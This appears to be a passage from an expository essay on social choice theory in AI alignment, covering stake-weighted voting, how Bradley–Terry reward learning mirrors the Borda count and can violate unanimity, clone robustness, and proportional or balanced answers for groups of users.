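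Suppose 100 people vote on whether a city's chatbot must reply in a format that works with screen readers. The format makes replies slightly slower, which lowers the welfare of 90 people by 1 unit each, while 10 blind users gain 20 units each. The proposal loses by 90 to 10, although it would raise total welfare by 110 units. The votes would be the same if each blind user gained 2,000 units, so there is no upper limit on the welfare that can be lost when votes are weighted equally.

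In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A stake is the difference a decision makes to someone's interests, so strong feelings alone do not justify extra votes. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election.

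They support this with a theorem. For each pair of options, give every voter a weight equal to the difference between how well the two options serve that person's interests, measured on a scale that can give priority to people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total on that scale, because the weighted margin is the difference between the two totals. In the screen-reader example, 200 beats 90. Majority cycles can't occur, because totals always form an order.

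The theorem, however, assumes that someone can measure every person's stake in comparable units. If they already knew which side each person's interests were on, they could skip the vote, so the method makes most sense when it is easier to see how much a decision matters to people than which option serves them best. For example, a city can tell that the format of a chatbot's replies matters greatly to blind users without knowing which format they would choose.

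Knowing exactly how strongly voters feel would make the worst outcome of a vote much better. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) treats a voter's dissatisfaction with an option as a distance. With two options, a simple majority can choose one with up to three times the lowest possible total dissatisfaction. If the rule can weight votes by the exact strength of each preference, the factor falls to √2, or about 1.4. One of the paper's rules limits the weight of even the most passionate voter.

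Stakes can also decide whether people have authorised a system at all. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, counts a decision as authorised if the people who consent hold at least a share θ of the total stake:

sum of the stakes of those who consent ≥ θ × sum of all stakes

The 10 blind users hold 200 of the 290 units at stake, or 69%, so with a two-thirds threshold they could authorise the new format even if everyone else objected. Farzulla's own principle sets the threshold θ at 100%, so anyone with a stake of any size can block the decision. Whoever decides which people have no stake then has great power. Farzulla acknowledges that a yes/no record of consent can't distinguish enthusiasm from reluctant acceptance, or from consent that people gave because all their options were bad.

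*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a working algorithm that gives participants unequal weights. The researchers developed it with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Each participant trained a model of their own judgement to rank the charities that could receive each donation, and the algorithm combined these rankings using the Borda count. The researchers asked participants how much influence each group should have, and all but one wanted it to depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteer drivers and 11% to donors. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes.

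Participants gave the staff the most votes, largely because the staff knew the whole operation best. This reasoning is close to John Stuart Mill's case for giving educated people extra votes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject. Under their principle, the people who eat the food would probably have a large share of the votes, but none of them took part, and charity workers spoke for them. Under Bachmann and colleagues' model, the staff would not be voters at all, because their organisation runs the system. The weights had broad support among participants, but that doesn't show whether other people would have agreed.

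A rule with unequal weights can still satisfy the other axioms. A voter with a weight of three is equivalent to three people with identical ballots. If no single ballot can hurt the person who casts it, three copies can't either, so a weighted Borda count still satisfies participation. It also satisfies monotonicity, for the same reason as before. A limited form of anonymity holds too, because people with the same weight can swap ballots without changing the result. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) extends the idea of copies to fractional weights by treating weights of 1.5 and 1 as three copies and two copies.

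The same method works for numerical thresholds. Suppose two claimants propose maximum error rates of 1% and 2% for the benefits tool, and three other taxpayers propose 6%, 8% and 10%. The median is 6%. If each claimant's proposal counts three times, the median falls to 2%.

The difficult part is agreeing on the weights. People who report their own stakes have a reason to exaggerate them. Even philosophers who favour weighting votes disagree about the measure. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare three criteria and argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's is open to serious objections. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to settle the weights democratically at each stage of development, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. The council would also need a voting rule, and without an agreed measure of stakes, its members would probably have to start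 with one vote each.

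## How reward learning fares on unanimity, majority rule and duplicate options

Anonymity, participation and monotonicity do not determine which response a reward model should score highest. Unanimity determines which of two responses should score higher when everyone prefers the same one, and majority axioms determine the ranking in many other cases. If a reward model can give each response any score, standard reward learning satisfies unanimity but can fail to score the majority's first choice highest. If the scores must come from a formula that also works for new responses, it can violate unanimity too. Adding near-copies of a response already in the data can also change which response scores highest.

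### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing y over z depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of choosing y over z = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who actually prefer y to z. Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

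L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum covers every pair of responses in both directions. A pair adds a lot to the loss if most people choose y but the scores make that choice look unlikely.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give assumes that we know every P(y ≻ z) exactly and that each response can have any score. Suppose also that every pair counts equally. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes at the rate

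Σ over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum this rate must be zero for every response, since otherwise a small change in some score would reduce the loss. So for every y,

Σ over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ over z of P(y ≻ z)

A response's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in its head-to-head contests, so the right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the value of that quantity predicted from the fitted scores. The fitted scores can therefore mispredict individual contests, but they must reproduce every response's Borda score.

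Including y's comparison with itself in both sums adds ½ to each side. The left-hand side becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) = Σ over z of σ(t − r(z)) is the same function for every response. F always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score.

We can check this on the profile where 60 people rank A over B over C and 40 rank B over C over A. Dividing the Borda totals of 120, 140 and 40 by 100 gives 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4. If we fix A's score at 0 and solve the equations, B scores about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

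| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A's two predictions add up to 1.2, as they should, but the scores imply that most people prefer B to A. A therefore loses, even though it is the majority's first choice and 60 in 100 people prefer it to B. Later training can then make B's small lead decisive. If β in the standard formula is 10, a language model that starts by giving the three answers equally often will end up giving B about 95% of the time.

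*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern with five people and three colours. Three of the five like blue best, but red wins. The paper gives this as a reason to replace reward learning with maximal lotteries, which always select a Condorcet winner if there is one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failures that common training methods inherit, including the Borda count's neglect of Condorcet winners and its sensitivity to similar options.

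Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. The classic complaint is that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Whether broad acceptability or strong support matters more probably depends on the question, since we may want a bland answer about a disputed election but we don't want a bland short story.

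Developers can change the winner through choices that look purely technical, such as which responses to compare. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the fitted scores' dependence on the sampled comparisons as a key limitation of RLHF. Each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. B leads because it wins 100% of its comparisons with C, while A wins only 60%, so the lead shrinks as C becomes rarer. B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses.

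Another such choice is how to record disagreement. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so discarding the minority's choices puts A first instead of B.

### How a weighted sum can break unanimity

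Reward learning satisfies unanimity when every response can have any score, because the Borda count does. A practical reward model, however, calculates scores from shared features. In one common design, a language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with only the weights learned in training.

A weighted sum can't produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight reverses it. No weight produces the other four orders.

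This restriction can make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove this, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, using a counterexample with six responses and two features. Suppose the first feature is how playful a response is and the second is how detailed it is, both measured relative to a response c. Three of the responses are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The other three are near-copies of these. Responses a′ and b′ are less playful than a and b by a small amount e, and c′ = (−e, 2e) is less playful than c by e and more detailed by 2e.

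Sixty percent of the annotators like playfulness and detail equally, so their weights are (1, 1). The other 40% dislike playfulness and don't care about detail, so their weights are (−1, 0). The table uses e = 0.01.

| Response | Playfulness | Detail | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| a′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
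| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| b′ | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| c′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c. The 60% lose 0.01 from the drop in playfulness but gain 0.02 from the added detail, while the 40% gain 0.01 from the drop in playfulness alone. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit gives playfulness a weight of about 0.26 and detail a weight of about 0.02, so c′ loses more from being less playful than it gains from being more detailed, and it ranks below c.

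As e shrinks, the fitted weights approach (0.27, 0). We can see why from a, b and c alone. On each of their three pairs, 60% of people prefer the response that comes first in the alphabet, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. Playfulness takes the values 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.27 on playfulness gives this spacing, and any weight on detail would change it. The unanimous comparison between c′ and c has almost no effect on the fit, because two such similar responses get nearly the same score under any moderate weights, so the other 14 pairs, on which people disagree, determine the result. With e = 0.1, the unanimous pair matters more, and the fit ranks c′ above c.

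The printed proof contains a slip, which Nasipuri and colleagues say can be corrected without losing the theorem. For the Bradley–Terry fit, one way to correct it is to make c′ gain twice as much detail as it loses in playfulness. In the full theorem, Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail for any weighted-sum reward that developers fit by minimising a convex loss of the usual kinds, not only the Bradley–Terry loss.

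In the same example, the fitted weights violate a majority axiom called pairwise majority consistency. If the majority's choices on each pair form a ranking without cycles, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the axiom requires the rule to return it. Here the majority's ranking is that of the 60%, and the weights (1, 1) produce it, but the fitted weights put c above c′. Reward learning with unrestricted scores also fails this axiom, since it returns B, A, C on the 60/40 profile when the majority's ranking is A, B, C.

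This would do very little harm in the example, because the two scores differ by only 0.002. Even with β = 50, training would raise the probability of c relative to c′ by only about a tenth. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. They also assume that every annotator ranks all the responses, which makes the failure more striking, because collecting more data from these annotators would not prevent it. I expect most violations of this kind to involve similar responses, as here, but the theorem does not limit how large they can be.

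### Imposing both axioms at once

Since the majority's ranking was available in that example, one might try fitting the weights to the majority's choice on each pair, as many developers already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. When scores must be weighted sums, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate unanimity. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Sometimes no set of weights agrees with all the majorities, so the rule has to go against at least one of them, and that one may be unanimous.

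One proposed repair to reward learning is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It first finds every pair of responses on which all annotators agree and discards any ranking that contradicts one of them. It then gives first place to the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that some set of weights can put first. Keeping that choice fixed, it fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list.

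In the six-response example, a wins five contests, a′ four, b three, b′ two, c′ one and c none. The weights (1, 1) produce this order, so the rule returns it and ranks c′ above c.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties. It satisfies unanimity because it considers only rankings that respect unanimous pairs. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency because counting head-to-head wins reproduces the majority's ranking whenever there is one. It satisfies majority consistency, meaning that a response most annotators rank first comes first. Such a response wins all its head-to-head contests, and some set of weights can put it first because the proof assumes that each annotator's own ranking comes from a weighted sum. The rule also satisfies winner monotonicity, which is monotonicity for the first-place response.

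Dai and Fleisig had doubted that majority consistency could carry over to reward models, which don't choose a single winner. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by applying it to the ranking of a fixed list of responses, so their guarantees cover only that list. Many sets of weights can produce the same ranking of the listed responses but rank new ones differently.

The rule also fails separability, which requires that if the data from two groups of annotators each produce the same ranking, the combined data produce it too. Another rule, which picks the available ranking that disagrees least often with annotators, satisfies separability but breaks unanimity. Requiring it to match the annotators on every pair where they all agree makes it fail separability.

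Developers can use leximax Copeland without full rankings if they know who wins each contest and which contests are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. This works well for clear majorities but is much less convincing for unanimity, because a sample can't rule out a single dissenter in a large population.

We also may not want majority axioms at all. On the 60/40 profile, leximax Copeland chooses A if the features allow it, even though 40 people rank A last. In the six-response example, it adopts the 60%'s entire ranking, so the 40% get their way only where they already agree with the majority.

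### More flexible models, more even data, or a little slack

Thousands of annotators rarely all agree on which of two responses is better. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response is better than another on all three, a reward model that scores it lower is hard to defend.

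Hollender and Kraiczy first prove that a more flexible formula does not necessarily solve the problem. Unanimity and pairwise majority consistency can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer, if their parameters are suitably limited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for the much larger networks in use today.

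Flexibility can still help, because a sufficiently flexible model could score each response in any fixed set independently, which would restore unanimity. The proofs instead fix the model first and then construct responses on which it violates unanimity. The counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs don't establish how often real datasets contain anything like these constructions.

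More detailed features can also create a new problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three responses whose majority preferences form a cycle. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, the model must give them the same score, even though people prefer one of them. If the features separate all three, the model could score them differently, but no scores can match a cycle. More detailed features therefore reduce the error from treating different responses as the same, but they can increase the error from cycles because more cycles become visible. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

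Hollender and Kraiczy have more success changing the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in feature space. Long arrows, and arrows in common directions, have the most influence on the fit. In the six-response example, the arrow between a and c is 100 times as long as the one between c and c′. Rescaling every arrow to the same length changes the fitted weights from about (0.26, 0.02) to roughly (0.1, 1), and c′ rises above c.

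Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted-sum reward satisfies unanimity, even on comparisons that are not in the data, if at least two voters want different things and the arrows have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions. Equal lengths alone aren't enough in general, and their counterexample with lengths that vary by direction shows that evenly spread directions alone aren't enough either. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* claimed more broadly that data covering the space evenly restores the axiomatic guarantees. The revised paper limits this claim to unanimity and proves that pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

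Developers can easily rescale the arrows, but covering all directions evenly is hard when an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and they might have to collect many comparisons that no user would care about. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that failing the majority axiom is a drawback here. If voters fall into two camps, pairwise majority consistency makes the reward switch completely from the first camp's preferences to the second's when the first camp's share drops from 51% to 49%. A compromise that shifts gradually with the size of the camps may well be better.

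Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and the comparisons as given and measure how far the scores must depart from a weighted sum to satisfy both axioms. They add an adjustment, called slack, to each response's score:

score = weighted sum of features + slack

They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest total slack that puts every preferred response ahead by a chosen margin. If majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough majority comparisons to break the cycles, but keeps all the unanimous ones. It always has a solution, whereas leximax Copeland returns nothing when no weights respect every unanimous pair.

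In the six-response example, the weights (1, 1) satisfy both axioms, so no slack is needed for a margin of up to 0.01. The failure there comes from the loss, not from the use of weighted sums. When slack is needed, the features may be the cause, but a margin that is too large can also require it.

The total slack needed is at most the margin times n²/4, where n is the number of responses. Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to discuss. In each vote, five people ranked four statements. For 500 votes, with 2,000 statements and a margin of 0.00001, the bound is 10, but the slack needed averaged about 0.002.

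A new response has no slack, so a developer can score it only by the weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also tried a version that penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong, and counted the pairs that each method reversed when slack was left out.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with a weighted sum | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
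| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These large differences show that weighted sums could have respected most of the majorities that the standard fit reversed. However, the researchers counted errors on the same comparisons they had used to choose the weights. With 768 features and only four statements in each vote, a method that optimizes directly for those comparisons can easily fit them, so its advantage could be much smaller on new statements.

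### What duplicates do to the result

Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. If a developer samples ten responses to a question, seven might be paraphrases of one answer. That number depends on how the model generates text and is weak evidence of how many people like the answer, so it shouldn't affect the result.

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones. Two options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. Under this criterion, adding a clone shouldn't change which answer wins. In the 60/40 profile, B and C are clones because everyone ranks C directly below B. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 under the Borda count, but with C included, B wins by 140 to 120. This happens because the 40 people who dislike A now rank it two places below B instead of one, which doubles B's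 lead over A on their ballots.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward learning, where exact copies are easy to remove but near-copies are not. They measure the similarity of two responses by the distance between their embeddings. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one gives the two responses scores within δ of each other and changes no existing response's score by more than δ. This is stricter than Tideman's requirement in one way, because it protects all the scores, not only the winner.

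Standard reward learning fails this test too. Suppose we add three paraphrases of B to the 60/40 profile, so similar to the original that annotators split evenly between any two versions. C's share of the responses falls from a third to a sixth. B wins only if that share is above a fifth, so A now wins instead. Adding three paraphrases of A rather than B would also make A win.

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give less weight to responses that resemble others. Imagine every possible response as a point in a space. The weight w(y) is the share of that space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The loss becomes

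L(r) = −Σ w(y) × w(z) × P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

plus a small penalty on large scores. Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1), the copy takes 0.395 and leaves the original only 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

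The new loss ranks responses by weighted win rate, where each win counts in proportion to the weight of the response beaten. If the four versions of B share a third of the weight and A and C have a third each, B wins, as it did before we added the paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones whenever annotators' preferences change gradually as responses become less similar.

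The proof requires people to be nearly indifferent between close copies, so it doesn't cover Tideman's kind of clone. All 100 people prefer B to C, even if the two are similar in content. Suppose C is close enough to B that A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each. B's weighted win rate is then 57.5% and A's is 55%, so B still wins, although A would win if we deleted C. Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect them, however close the copies are.

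To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Standard reward learning scored descriptions of romance highest on the original data, but descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave each topic roughly the same average score in both cases. The experiment demonstrates the effect, but with simulated annotators and a dataset the researchers designed for the purpose. They say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

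The method also depends heavily on how we measure similarity. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" differ by one word, and an embedding could easily place them close together, although one of them might kill the patient. The assumption that preferences change gradually fails there, so the guarantee no longer holds. The method also depends on the choice of space. The Paris experiment used a cube with as many dimensions as the embedding, and many points in such a cube may not correspond to any sensible text. A garbled response far from all the others could then receive a large weight, and other responses would gain a lot from beating it.

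Whoever chooses the similarity measure also decides which opinions count as different. If an embedding groups answers mainly by topic, two opposing answers about abortion might share the weight of one answer, while two versions of the same answer in different styles each get full weight. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers using the method don't have to detect duplicates but must still specify when two responses count as close. Annotators could help, for example by marking which pairs they consider equivalent, though they may disagree about those too.

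## Fair shares for groups in a model's answers

Suppose 51 people in 100 want a chatbot to answer a question one way and 49 want the opposite answer. Unanimity doesn't apply, because the two sides disagree, and majority rule selects the first answer. A chatbot that always gave that answer would satisfy both axioms, but the 49 would never get the answer they want. An election for mayor can't avoid this kind of result, since a town has only one mayor. But a chatbot may answer the same question a million times, and it could give the second answer some of the time.

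How often the trained model gives the answer preferred by 51 of 100 people depends on β, the strength of training's push towards high scores. If the original model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time with β = 1, which matches the split, and 98% of the time with β = 100. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without any limit on this push, the model always gives the majority's answer. It also does so under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which skips the reward model and trains the language model towards a maximal lottery. If two of the 51 then changed their minds, the model would always give the other answer.

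### A minimum share for each group

Kim and colleagues propose an axiom against this, population-proportional alignment. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same option first, and require for every group that

probability of the group's favourite ÷ group's share of the voters ≥ α

where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. With α = 0.5, a group with 20% of the voters would get its favourite answer at least 10% of the time. With α = 1, every group gets exactly its share. A rule that draws one voter at random and gives that person's favourite answer achieves this, but it has to know people's favourites. Reward learning usually has only pooled comparisons of pairs, and these don't reveal how many people rank each option first. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations.

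| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | One third each: ABC, BAC, CAB | Two thirds ABC, one third CBA |
| Prefer A to B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer A to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer B to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Rank A first | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Rank B first | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rank C first | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two populations produce identical comparisons, so any rule that uses only comparisons must treat both populations alike and can't give exact shares in both.

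The comparisons do set an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B and A to C, so this group can't be larger than A's support in its worst head-to-head contest. Kim and colleagues call this lowest support u and set each option's probability in proportion to it:

probability of y = u(y) ÷ sum of u over all options

In the table, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of B and C, so A gets 50% and the others get 25% each. In the first population, the groups that favour B and C get three quarters of their share, as do the groups that favour A and C in the second. No rule could guarantee every group a larger fraction of its share from these data, because giving every group that might exist its full share would require probabilities that add up to 4/3.

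The guaranteed α is always at least 1 divided by the sum of the u values, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons. It can reach 1, as it does on the earlier 60/40 profile (60 ABC, 40 BCA), where u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. There the rule gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and never gives C, which everyone ranks below B. In general, the rule satisfies unanimity and monotonicity, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

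The guarantee can be very weak when there are many options. Suppose there are M options and every comparison splits 50/50. Some option then gets a probability of at most 1/M, yet half the voters might rank it first and the other half last. No rule based on comparisons can therefore guarantee an α above 2/M, which is 0.1 for 20 options and 0.002 for 1,000. Typical cases should be better. In simulations with 20 options and 1,000 voters who partly agreed, the guarantee averaged 0.34.

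Near-copies of an answer are a more practical problem. If we add three paraphrases of B to the 60/40 profile, and annotators split evenly between any two versions, each version of B has a u of 0.4. Together they have 1.6 against A's 0.6, so A's probability falls from 60% to 27%, although nobody has changed their mind about A. To prevent this, a developer would have to group similar answers before applying the rule.

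Better data would help more than a better formula. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results in which one comparison from each annotator is not enough to reveal the full mix of preferences in the population, but two are, if each annotator's two comparisons are kept together and the preferences have a fairly simple structure.

### Tests on films and language models

Some developers may want to favour popular options more strongly. Kim and colleagues add a parameter for this, here called b, and make each probability proportional to u × exp(b × u). With b = 10, the rule picks A 92% of the time in the 60/40 profile, instead of 60%. As b grows without limit, the rule always picks the option with the highest u. This is the maximin rule. It elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so it can leave a minority of 49% with nothing.

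They first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and calculated how often to recommend each film. They measured how often voters preferred the recommended film to one drawn at random (the win rate), and the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any group received (the proportionality level).

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
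|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| New rule, b = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| New rule, very large b | 0.778 | 0 |

With b = 0, every group got at least 49% of its share, but the recommendations did only modestly better than random ones, which would have a win rate of 0.5. This is partly because comparisons give loose limits on group sizes. The u values averaged 0.189, so the limits for the 20 groups added up to about 3.8, while the true shares add up to 1. Some loss is also inevitable because the win rate rewards a system for always recommending what most people like.

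The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared the results with those from direct preference optimisation (DPO). In one test they asked for a favourite colour out of ten, using 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated voters. The other two tests used 52,000 ordinary prompts and a simulated population whose preferences were split 80/20, between simple and PhD-level answers in one test and between friendly and unfriendly answers in the other. GPT-4.1 wrote the example answers and classified the trained model's output. Win rates here are against the original model.

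| Test | Measure | b = 0 | b = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| | Proportionality level | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| | Proportionality level | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| | Proportionality level | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The trade-off is clear for colours but much weaker in the other tests, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to errors in GPT-4.1's classifications. I still find the expertise result discouraging. With only two kinds of answer, the formula should produce an exact 80/20 split, yet one group got just 14% of its share, hardly more than under DPO. Either the training didn't implement the rule or the measurement was poor, so we can't yet say that the method gives groups fair shares in a real chatbot.

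### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach keeps annotators' disagreement in the reward itself. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. Two models are enough for the 60/40 profile. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 40%.

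In practice the match is approximate. If ε is the average squared gap between the two shares, the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. The researchers build the ensemble one model at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested this on four datasets with models based on Meta's Llama 3. On new prompts, two to four reward models matched annotators' disagreements better than any single model could if it always picked the same side of a given pair. This is a fairly weak baseline, since such a model is wrong by at least 40 percentage points on every pair that splits 60/40.

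Calibration also doesn't guarantee fair shares. An ensemble matching either population in the first table would be perfectly calibrated to the same comparisons. Suppose the first population is the real one, but training produces an ensemble matching the second. If a chatbot then draws one model at random and gives the answer that model ranks highest, B never appears, although a third of people rank it first. Kim and colleagues' rule would give B 25% of the time.

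The method can also remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with little loss of calibration. This could keep dangerous views out of the ensemble, but a small minority with reasonable views might disagree just as often.

Instead of drawing a model from an ensemble at random, a chatbot could show an answer from each model, combine the answers into one statement, or let users choose the model that suits them. Letting users choose seems best when an answer affects only the person who asked, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement when the answer affects other people too.

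### One answer that both sides accept

On political questions, it may be better to give a single answer that opposing sides can both accept. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls this "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained for that would have to hide good arguments.

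Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. We first discard every answer for which another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, we choose the answer with the smallest difference between s₁ and s₂. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally could be chosen.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* with 7,434 Americans, 20 disputed issues and 1,600 AI responses. Some responses argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

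| Type of response | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", at least one response to every issue scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is encouraging, but it shows only mild approval. Some people also objected strongly despite these averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side, mainly because they disapproved of including the other view.

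Equal approval, unlike proportionality, ignores the size of each side. A side with 5% of the population counts as much as one with 95%, which protects small minorities but could give a fringe view half of every answer. Stray and colleagues note that approval could instead be proportional to each side's size. Either way, someone has to decide what the sides are. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that neutrality is too subjective for any system to achieve fully, but that systems can approximate it.

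### Taking turns over many decisions

Temporal fairness concerns a whole sequence of decisions, since a group that loses every time has grounds for complaint that a group that loses once may not have. Bachmann and colleagues apply it to their university chatbot, which would be unfair if it repeatedly left out a university that offers relevant courses. They suggest that a group making up x% of the voters, weighted if necessary, should influence at least x% of the decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) develops formal versions of this idea for a series of votes.

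A group can win every vote without being a majority. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) gives the example of friends who vote each week on where to eat. A third of them always want the same pizza restaurant. The others hate pizza but can't agree on an alternative, so everyone eats pizza every week.

One solution is to give more weight to people who have lost earlier votes, as some of the rules in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) do. Suppose 60 people always want one option, 40 always want another, and each person's weight is 1 plus the number of times they have lost.

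| Round | Total weight of the 60 | Total weight of the 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | The 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | The 40 |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | The 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | The 60, by a tie-break |
| 5 | 120 | 160 | The 40 |

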